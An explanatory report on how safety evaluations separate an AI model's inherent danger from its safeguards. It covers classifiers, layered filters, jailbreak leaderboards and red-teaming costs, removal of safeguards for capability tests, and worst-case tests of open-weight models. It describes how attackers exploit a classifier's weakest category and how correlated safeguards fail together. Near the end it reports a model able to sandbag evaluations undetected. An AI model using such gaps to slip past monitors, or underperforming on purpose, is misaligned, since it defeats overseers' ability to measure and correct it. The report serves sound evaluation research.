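| WildGuard's estimated probability of harm | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% |
| Jev's estimate, reduced to safe or harmful | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

In the WildGuard run, harmful answers became about 20 times rarer, but the harm that got past the classifier barely changed. In the Jev run, harmful answers fell by more than a third, while the harm that got past the classifier nearly doubled. Training had mostly removed the harm that the classifier could detect. A developer should therefore be wary of guarding a model with the same classifier used to train it.

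The outcome depended on the training method. When Lee and colleagues used Jev's full probability instead of a two-way verdict, passed harm fell in all 11 runs, although its share of the remaining harm rose in most of them. The absolute figures are also uncertain. Passed harm in the WildGuard run more than doubled according to a second automated judge. In two of the runs that used Jev's probability, a human audit suggested that automated judges overstated the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

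Anthropic's figures give mixed evidence on how much f varies between finished models. In a prompt injection test on coding tasks, Anthropic added probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The attack success rate fell from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% for Mythos 5. The probes let through about 32% of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5 and 91% of those that would have worked on Mythos 5. These shares rest on a few dozen successful attacks per model, so the true difference could be much smaller. In an earlier browser test of four models, Anthropic's figures imply that its improved safeguards let through 14% to 20% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on each model.

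Because f depends on which attempts the model makes, multiplying an average p from one set of tests by an average f from another can give a wrong answer. Suppose a filter misses 2% of harmful attempts in hacking and 20% in biology, and that test cases are split equally between the two subjects. One model attempts harm in 40% of the hacking cases and 10% of the biology cases, and a second model does the reverse. Both have an average p of 25%, and the filter's average miss rate is 11%, so the product is 2.75% for both. The actual rates of harm are 1.4% for the first model and 4.1% for the second.

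Risk analysts have had the same problem with terrorism. To decide which sites to protect, American agencies used a formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that such methods can misdirect spending. The formula leaves out correlations between its factors, and these can reverse the ranking of risks. For example, terrorists may be more likely to attack a place because it is vulnerable.

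### Attackers and combined safeguards

People who attack AI systems look for weak points. Imagine a filter that misses 1% of nine kinds of harmful request and 50% of a tenth. If attackers choose among the ten at random, the filter misses 5.9% of their requests. If they discover the tenth kind and send only that, it misses 50%. Zhang and colleagues measured a larger change when one choice by the attacker took a classifier from blocking all 100 harmful requests to blocking none. After that choice, the classifier also passed every harmless request, so its verdicts no longer depended on the content.

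Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If f is 2% and attempts are independent, an attacker who can make 50 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past the safeguards. A rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to the risk from one determined person, unless the developer can detect repeated attempts and close the account.

Developers often combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. With two layers, f is the share that the first misses multiplied by the share *of those misses* that the second also misses. If the layers fail independently, the second share is the second layer's ordinary miss rate. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if they always fail in the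 same cases, the combined failure rate is 10%, the same as for a single layer.

Real safeguards seem to lie between these extremes. Lee and colleagues found that, of 267 harmful answers, the classifier Jev confidently passed 30 and a second classifier, Llama Guard 3, confidently passed 29. If their errors were independent, about three answers (1%) would have gotten past both classifiers, but 15 (nearly 6%) did.

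Stronger models may not fix this. In the human audit, Jev confidently passed ten answers whose final human label was harmful, and the frontier models that rechecked them caught only one. Ten answers are a small sample, and none of them was judged harmful by both human annotators. The classifiers may miss the same cases partly because those cases are unclear to people too.

In its browser test, Anthropic combined probes on incoming data with a classifier on the model's outgoing actions, and stated that the two layers "fail independently". Their different positions are a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, but they do not guarantee independence, because an attack that looks harmless as input may also lead to an action that looks harmless. Testing the claim would require the miss rates of each layer alone and of both together, but the browser results give only the combined rate.

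### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Medicine has a well-known example of mistaking good protection for low danger. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on the records of pneumonia patients to predict each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one model learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

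The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk. The records contained r, the death rate under treatment, but the hospitals needed something closer to p, the danger without it. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

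The researchers noticed the mistake because they could read the rules this model had learned. Neural networks predicted deaths more accurately, but the team decided not to use them on patients because nobody could see what similar errors they contained. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on the records of 9,847 patients from one of the original datasets. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also associated chest pain and chronic lung disease with a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier and more aggressive care.

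The prediction is still correct for some purposes. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer setting prices would be right to use the lower death rate, because patients with asthma will keep receiving intensive treatment. Similarly, r is the right figure for predicting harm from a hosted AI service whose safeguards will stay in place, but not for deciding whether those safeguards are necessary or whether to publish the model's weights.

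In both medicine and AI, the most dangerous cases tend to get the strongest protection. Doctors treated asthma patients intensively because they knew asthma was dangerous, and AI developers put their strictest filters on their most capable models. Ranking AI systems by failure rate could therefore place the most dangerous model among the safest.

The two cases differ in other respects. Doctors could not ethically withhold care to find out how many patients would die, whereas a developer can switch off a model's filters in a closed test environment. But the doctors already knew from experience that asthma was a serious risk factor, so the rule looked wrong to them. Nobody has comparable experience with a newly trained model, so a misleadingly low failure rate may not surprise anyone. A model's filters also face attackers who look for gaps, a problem that hospital care for pneumonia doesn't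 have.

### The audit risk model

Financial auditors routinely keep danger and protection apart. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the body that oversees audits of public companies in the United States, defines three kinds of risk:

- Inherent risk is the susceptibility of an item in the accounts to a material misstatement, before considering any related controls.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will not prevent or detect such a misstatement in time.
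- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will not detect a misstatement that exists.

Inherent risk corresponds to p and control risk to f. Textbooks often multiply inherent, control and detection risk to get audit risk, the risk that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 50% and control risk at 20%, and wants audit risk of no more than 5%. Detection risk can then be as high as 50%, because 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05.

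The standard allows auditors to rely on controls and set control risk below its maximum only if they have evidence from testing those controls. Without tests, control risk in the example would be 100%, and the auditor would have to reduce detection risk to 10% by checking much more thoroughly. The equivalent rule for AI would be to assume f is 100% until someone has tested the safeguards, which means treating an untested filter as no protection.

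Detection risk has a looser counterpart in AI. Evaluators can overlook harm, for instance when an automated judge labels a harmful answer as safe, and the recorded r is then too low. But audit risk is the risk of giving a wrong opinion, and auditors can reduce it by doing more work. More testing gives a better estimate of how much harm an AI system does, but doesn't reduce that harm unless the developer acts on the results.

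Auditors also can't run a company without its controls to see how many errors appear. They judge inherent risk from the characteristics of the accounts and other information about the company, so multiplying the factors can make a rough judgement look like a measurement. AI developers, by contrast, can measure p by experiment for many kinds of harm. Auditors do face adversaries, though, because managers may falsify accounts. The PCAOB warns that a weak control environment can create opportunities for them to do so, so poor protection can increase the number of attempts in auditing too.

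## What refusal tests and red-teaming measure

Refusal benchmarks and red-teaming exercises test how an AI system responds when someone asks it for help with something harmful. Testers usually run them on a released system with its safeguards on, so the result is an overall failure rate, r, that reflects both the model's behaviour and its safeguards. Published values of r are also hard to compare, because testers differ in how hard they attack a system and what they count as a failure.

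### Refusal benchmarks

A refusal benchmark is a fixed list of harmful requests. The tester sends each request to the system, usually once, and a grader labels the answers. The grader is normally another AI model, since people would take too long to read thousands of answers. The score is the share of requests that the system refused or answered harmlessly.

aiXamine's *Anthropic Red Team*, a test on a platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, is a typical example. Its prompts come from people who once attacked Anthropic's early models, but nobody attacks the model under test. GPT-4o gives each response a grade of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, running from extremely toxic or dangerous to completely harmless, and only a 1 counts as safe. Because the grader considers only harmlessness, a system that answered every request with a soup recipe would get a perfect score.

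Evaluators no longer learn much about the leading systems from plain requests on the most dangerous subjects. For the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four developers in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Every model refused almost all of the chemistry and explosives requests made without a jailbreak. A benchmark of those requests would have scored all the models near 100%, although some were easy to jailbreak.

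### Red-teaming and its units

Red-teamers keep trying different approaches after a refusal until one works or they run out of time, money or ideas. Their reports may give the share of attempts that succeeded, the hours a success took or what it cost.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of attempts. Gray Swan, an AI security company, introduces the tracker with the statement that it "tests AI models for harmful capabilities". The chemical and biological entries measure something else, as their full titles, *Chemical Misuse Safeguards* and *Biological Misuse Safeguards*, make clear. Each score is the chance that an attack seeking help with such weapons breaks the safeguards within one attempt. Three models released in November 2026 scored as follows:

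| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In chemistry, Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards failed four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra's. This does not mean that Neon is four times as hazardous, though the tracker's name could suggest it. If Astra is much more capable in chemistry, it could still be the more dangerous model once its safeguards fail. If attempts are independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the safeguards at least once after about 12 tries on Neon and 50 on Astra.

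Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded as attacks. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each. The average rate per message therefore doesn't show how often a typical or a skilled participant succeeds.

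Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated how much money an attacker with their tools would spend, on average, to find a universal jailbreak by random search. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. They built 1,500 attacks out of mostly public techniques, 1,000 by random combination and 500 with guidance from an experienced red-teamer. Screening the attacks on a few requests removed most of the failures before the full test. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

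| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), somewhat overstates how badly Grok did. It describes the $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every subject tested, but the technical report counts attacks that worked in only one subject, as most of the randomly built attacks did. None of the expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 reached the threshold on biology requests.

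Anthropic has compared human and automated attackers by their results and the time they took. Between April and September 2026, it offered outsiders rewards for breaking its biological weapons classifiers. It then gave an automated red-teaming system the same task. Eight questions and three generations of classifier made 24 pairings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the automated system matched the best human submission in one pairing and beat it in the other 23. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

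### How much a failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that the safeguards can fail against someone who makes that much effort. A more skilled attacker might need less time or money, so the safeguards may be even weaker than the test shows. A failed attack is less conclusive, because a better attacker might succeed.

In Anthropic's comparison, automated attackers did much better than humans against the same classifiers, so anyone who judged the classifiers by the human submissions alone would have overrated them. The earlier bounty on Fable 5, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, is therefore less reassuring. Automated attackers outside Anthropic might not do as well, because a company attacking its own classifiers may know things about them that outsiders don't.

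Inside knowledge of a safeguard helps testers find its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving US and UK government red-teamers direct access to the company's classifier scores, which let them refine their attacks and find vulnerabilities faster. The same safeguards would have looked stronger to a team that saw only the system's replies, which is all that most real attackers see. Results from testers with special access therefore tend to overstate what outsiders could do, but testers without it may miss what an insider could do.

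The $14,000 in FAR.AI's table is a statistical minimum for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools, not the price of breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about three in every thousand such attacks working. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they expect to be more expensive but particularly effective against the most robust systems. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an adaptive attack would cost more or less than $14,000.

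Grading errors can also hide successful jailbreaks. Red-teamers at FAR.AI checked 600 answers by hand and found that the automated grader had missed 23.6% of those that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks, and 33% in biology. If the errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The errors must be less even than that, because expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But missed jailbreaks could still have kept some attacks below the threshold, so the finding of no universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 is less reassuring than it looks. The positive results are more reliable, because the grader wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks.

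The UK AI Security Institute has put more sustained effort into breaking safeguards than most testers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about that work, Davies reported that his team had broken every frontier model it tested, though developers' safeguards had made this significantly harder. He gave the talk shortly after working with OpenAI on GPT-5, so his results do not cover the models in FAR.AI's table, but they show that a team with enough skill and time could find universal jailbreaks even in systems whose developers had invested heavily in defences. Anthropic seems to expect attackers to keep finding them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), it promises to maintain the rigour of its protections but adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

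Results also go out of date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. Fixing a filter can lower a system's break rate overnight without changing the model. Timm and colleagues reworked published attacks because developers tend to patch the exact versions that circulate. A benchmark that reuses well-known attacks may therefore mostly measure whether a developer has already seen them.

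### What an attacker would gain

A break rate doesn't measure the harm from a successful break, which depends on what the model can then do for the attacker. A model's capability and security can differ widely. In *Capability is closing the open-closed gap. Security is not*, the security vendor F5 ranked the open-weight model GLM-5.2 fourth of 31 on capability but 24th on its security index.

Some graders measure how useful a harmful answer would be better than others do. The least informative ones check only whether the system refused. aiXamine's grader looks for dangerous or toxic content, but it could fail a nonsensical bomb recipe just as it would a working one.

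Timm and colleagues set a higher standard. An answer had to comply with the request, stay relevant to the attacker's goal and contain at least half of the harmful content on a checklist written for that request. To make the checklists, the researchers collected ten answers to each request from a jailbroken DeepSeek model and had the same model extract the key information. An empty promise to help would fail this test. But if DeepSeek was wrong about a chemical process, another model could pass by making the same mistake. Subject experts reviewed half of the requests, but nobody with that expertise checked the answers. The human reviewers checked whether an answer had enough detail for an expert to judge its accuracy, not whether it was accurate.

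Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a reliable way to get "harmful, accurate information" for processes that take many interactions with a model. By that definition, a universal jailbreak has to produce correct help over a long task, so finding one is better evidence of danger than a count of single answers.

A stricter grader also makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of safeguards. Suppose two systems give in to the same attacks equally often, but the model in one lacks the information needed for a detailed answer. A lenient grader would record the same break rate for both, while a strict one would record a lower rate for that system, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. Testers can avoid this by reporting both how often the system complied and how often its compliance was useful.

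Even an accurate answer may be of little help. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to treat safety evaluations as experiments and to limit their claims to what the experiment measured. She gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol. This ability is not direct evidence that the model can help a user work out why their own experiment failed. Similarly, a chat transcript full of correct facts about a pathogen does not show whether the reader could act on them. Capability tests and uplift studies are better suited to measuring that.

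### When refusal shows a disposition

According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's guide for people who design these tests, a safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be, not specific capabilities. The guide reduces this to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" This view differs from the reading so far, which treats refusal mainly as a protection that might fail.

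When a model identifies a request as harmful and declines it, the model itself has prevented the harm, and it is likely to do the same in situations that no filter covers. Anthropic also tests well-intentioned requests that carry a high risk of accidental harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A refusal may leave the person to guess, while a careless answer could be dangerous. A filter that can only block or pass the exchange could not produce a careful answer, so a good score on such questions is evidence about the model.

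A refusal test is therefore partly a test of disposition if the request reaches the model and the grader sees the model's own answer. Both conditions hold when a tester runs an open-weight model without filters. They may also hold for a hosted system on subjects that its filters don't cover. The baseline then determines whether the refusal counts as part of the model's character or as a safeguard inside the weights. Timm and colleagues count safety training among the developer's defences, while Anthropic counts its effects as part of the model's propensity, so both would include the same refusal in their scores under different names.

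Anthropic's reading does not hold when a classifier screens the model's requests or answers. If the classifier blocks a request before the model answers, or passes it to another model as Fable 5's does, the result does not measure the tested model's disposition. A classifier that checks the model's answers can be even more misleading. A model that agreed to every harmful request could get a perfect refusal score if the classifier caught all of its answers, because the grader would see only the replacement message.

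The cause of a low break rate can be unclear even when testers know a good deal about the system. Timm and colleagues write that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering, and they offer two possible explanations, either of which would lower the break rate. One is that the model has more room to notice that something is wrong, which would reflect its disposition and its skill at recognising attacks. The other is that a separate monitor has more reasoning to read and flag, which would reflect the safeguards.

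A model may give in to an attack because it doesn't understand what a disguised request is for, not because it is willing to do harm. A model that understands and helps anyway has a worse disposition, but the two may give identical answers. The severity of the harm, which Anthropic includes in its definition, also depends partly on capability, because equally willing models can differ greatly in how much damage their help would do. A safety evaluation in Anthropic's sense therefore can't leave capability out completely, even when the tester has removed every filter.

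Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, so a tester with an exemption could repeat a refusal test with the classifiers off. If the system refused 98% of the requests with them on and 60% with them off, the 60% would be the better estimate of the model's own tendency to refuse.

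## What capability tests without safeguards measure

A refusal test shows little about what a model could do if it complied, so evaluators remove the safeguards before measuring capability. But this is hard to do cleanly, and a low score can still have several causes.

### Taking the safeguards away

Evaluators have three main ways to limit the effect of safeguards on a capability test. They can ask the developer to switch off the classifiers, which leaves the trained refusals in place. They can test a helpful-only version of the model. Or they can test the released model with questions that draw on the same skills as dangerous ones but are harmless enough for it to answer.

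SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, used all three approaches on OpenAI's latest flagship model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions that share an underlying model but have different safeguards. One benchmark tests whether an AI agent can get past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The share of requests refused depended entirely on the version:

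| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Production safeguards on | 100% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| No biological safeguards ("railfree") | 0% |

The railfree version scored 69.8% on the task. Someone who tested only the production versions would have learned nothing about this skill, because the system blocked every request. They would also have missed that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost never refused such requests with the classifiers off, although earlier OpenAI models always had. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported this problem.

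Switching off the classifiers isn't always enough to reveal capability. Even with them off, the updated version refused everything, so only the railfree version showed what the model could do.

Using harmless questions avoids much of this difficulty. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems but leaves out overtly hazardous material. All four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio plotted scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio also excluded refused answers from these scores. Changing the safeguards barely affected the results, as expected of a test that measures capability.

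Whether a capability test requires removing a model's safeguards can depend on the subject. When OpenAI used o3 as a baseline in 2025, it chose a helpful-only version for biology but the ordinary version for hacking, where o3 refused only 0.7% of the time.

### The Safety Gap study

In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI measured the "safety gap" in two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. The gap is the difference, with and without safeguards, in a model's "effective dangerous capabilities", meaning its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests.

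A direct test would need a collection of realistic dangerous requests, with expert answers for comparison. The researchers knew of no such collection, and publishing one would be risky, so they measured knowledge and willingness separately.

To test knowledge, the researchers used WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves. For example, one asks which phase mustard gas is in at room temperature. The researchers checked which of the four options the model gave the highest probability instead of reading its written answer, so they got an answer even from a model that would have refused.

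The test of willingness used one AI model to write harmful requests and a second to discard any that seemed safe. This left 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. An automated grader then judged whether each tested model complied.

The score is accuracy multiplied by compliance. The table shows the biology results with safeguards and after the researchers removed them with the only technique they applied to every model size. Sizes are in billions of weights.

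| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 1% → 33% |
| Llama 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 2% → 47% |
| Llama 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0% → 53% |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 15% → 64% |
| Llama 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 3% → 68% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 38% → 23% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 50% → 53% |
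| Qwen 7B | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 32% → 74% |
| Qwen 32B | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 16% → 78% |
| Qwen 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 18% → 77% |

With safeguards on, the Llama models scored 3% or less at every size except 70B. Without safeguards, the score rose from 33% for the smallest model to 68% for the largest. Removing safeguards also raised the largest model's scores from 4% to 64% in chemistry and from 3% to 54% in hacking.

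Dombrowski and colleagues describe the score with safeguards as roughly constant across model sizes, because larger models knew more but also refused more reliably. That fits the Llama models, except the 70B, but not Qwen, whose score with safeguards fell from 50% at 1.5B to 18% at 72B. Someone who tested only the released Qwen models would have concluded that the larger ones were less dangerous, although they were far more dangerous without safeguards.

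Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy in most cases, so the safeguards were hiding the models' knowledge, not reducing it. The smallest Qwen model was an exception. It already complied with most requests, and the attempt to remove its safeguards made it less accurate and less compliant.

Some of the rise in the unprotected scores comes from greater compliance rather than greater knowledge. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, accuracy grew by a factor of 1.5 and compliance by a factor of 1.4, so compliance accounts for nearly half of the increase. A second technique for removing safeguards raised compliance to at least 98% in every model on which it worked that had at least 7 billion weights, and it raised Llama 70B's score from 64% to 81%. The unprotected score therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the tester removed the safeguards.

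Guessing also inflates the scores. A model that knew nothing would get about 25% of four-option questions right, so if it complied with every request, it would score about 25% for dangerous capability.

The models in this study are now old, and their safeguards were mainly refusal training. Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern, and that the gap might differ in models designed to resist tampering.

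### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

Suppose a model would answer 70% of requests correctly if it tried all of them, and it complies with 50%. Multiplying these gives 35%, but that equals the share of requests the model answers correctly only if it would be as accurate on the requests it refuses as it is on the ones it answers.

Out of 100 requests, the model complies with 50 and knows the answers to 70. If it knows the answers to all 50, it answers 50% of the requests correctly. If the 30 that it would get wrong are all among those 50, it answers only 20% correctly. For accuracy a and compliance c, the true share can lie anywhere in this range:

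max(0, a + c − 1) ≤ true share ≤ min(a, c)

The range is narrow when either figure is close to 0% or 100%, so the main result still holds. For Llama 405B, the true share would be at most 3% with safeguards on and between 65% and 80% without them. For Qwen 1.5B, the ranges are 42% to 67% with safeguards and 46% to 67% without, so even the direction of its small gap is uncertain.

These ranges assume that accuracy on WMDP carries over to the harmful requests. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Writing out a correct procedure is also harder than choosing among four options.

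The upper limit also assumes that refusals contain no useful help. SecureBio found otherwise when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the biological content filter off. On several protein design tasks, the model's accuracy was higher than the share of runs in which it did not refuse. On one task, every run contained a statement of refusal, yet the model still earned points. It would decline, suggest a safer alternative, and then give information that partly answered the original request. Counting such answers as refusals understates how much the model could help a wrongdoer.

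SecureBio often corrects for refusals differently, by leaving out the refused questions and scoring the rest. On a test about work with dangerous human pathogens, Anthropic's Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 by this method but had refused more than 90% of the questions. The comparison is hard to interpret because the few questions Opus 4 answered may have been easier or harder than average. If a model refuses 90 questions out of 100 and gets 7 of the other 10 right, its corrected score is 70%, but it might be able to answer anywhere from 7 to 97 of the 100 correctly.

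### Worst-case tests of open-weight models

When their study was published, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models tested them rigorously with safeguards removed. OpenAI did so the following month, before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing power but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of the larger gpt-oss model to refuse almost nothing, and other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

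One biology test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the version trained for biology exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. Part of the increase came from removing refusals and part from new skill, so the released model did not already have all of that ability. Wallace and colleagues therefore also reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing. On a separate test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the version trained for biology still scored below the expert baseline.

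Safeguards did not affect the hacking results, because the original model never refused the hacking tests. Extra training raised its score on professional-level contest problems only slightly, within the margin of error. On more realistic simulated networks, every version of the model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

On most tests, the strengthened versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold in either subject, even after adversarial training, and the company released the weights.

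Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why the test may have missed some capability. Their training data was small and patchy, their supporting software was simple, and an attacker might add back biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They found some evidence that restoring those texts might not help much. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. The two still did about equally well on biology tests once neither refused, so halving the data apparently had little effect.

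Stricter filtering can have a larger effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering was effective and selective in specialised protein models, but that its effects may not last through further training. A filtered model that scores low on a capability test may therefore score higher after it is retrained.

Other developers have since adopted worst-case tests. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, included one in its assessment of its open-weight model Inkling and a smaller version. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. This standard considers only the added risk, so a dangerous model could meet it if equally dangerous ones were already public. Wallace and colleagues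 warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

Some released models refuse so little that testers hardly need a helpful-only version. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and dual-use biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind leading closed models and refused none of the tasks. Its score therefore measured capability, even though SaferAI tested the model as released.

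Z.ai has since helped to write guidelines that call for worst-case testing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats tests under adversarial retraining as a necessary step before developers release a model's weights. It also advises them to estimate the safety gap before training, and to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the model's tools or the form of release.

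Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds". Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, deny that tests can provide upper bounds.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with better tools, more training or a different prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish only lower bounds on capability, and that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has been good enough.

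Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark. Another team put new supporting software around the same model, without changing its weights, and the figure rose to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. The first result had therefore mostly measured the testers' software.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that a test could, in principle, rule out misuse if the testers were better than any attacker at drawing out the model's abilities. OpenAI had this kind of advantage with gpt-oss because it used its own most effective training methods. But that advantage can disappear once the weights are public, since attackers can keep trying for years and use methods developed after the testing ended. The upper bounds that Tse and colleagues have in mind are best read as estimates of what attackers can do with methods no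 better than the testers' own.

Testers can look for signs that more effort would not help. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss at hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them. This is good evidence that they had gained nearly all they could from those methods, but the GPT-4 Turbo result shows how much a new method can add.

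A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that the model could strategically underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had pushed it to evade the monitors, so this is evidence that the model can sandbag, but not that it tends to do so unprompted. Sandbagging casts doubt mainly on low scores, because a model cannot fake a success by holding back. It therefore gives no reason to doubt that GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking.

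Retraining a model on correct answers may stop it from sandbagging, but only if people can supply those answers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this would not work for skills beyond human ability, such as finding kinds of security flaws that nobody has thought of.

Helpful-only versions have problems too. Llama 405B still failed to comply with about a fifth of the biological requests after its safeguards were removed. The technique that Dombrowski and colleagues used on every model size also typically lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, so a tester who looked only at those results would have missed the damage. Their other technique did not have this effect on trivia answers.

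Commercial models show a similar difference. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model that refuses fewer security requests than the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reports that Cyber does worse than Sol at discovering vulnerabilities and writing reports, which OpenAI attributes to Cyber's shorter, less detailed write-ups. Testing a version that refuses less can therefore underestimate what the standard model would do if someone got past its refusals.

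Even perfect elicitation would measure only performance on the chosen tasks. In a companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list three assumptions behind any claim that a test shows an existing model to be safe:

- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous tasks they represent.
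- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think all three are easier to justify for human misuse than for an AI system acting on its own, which might cause harm in ways that don't require any of the tested skills.

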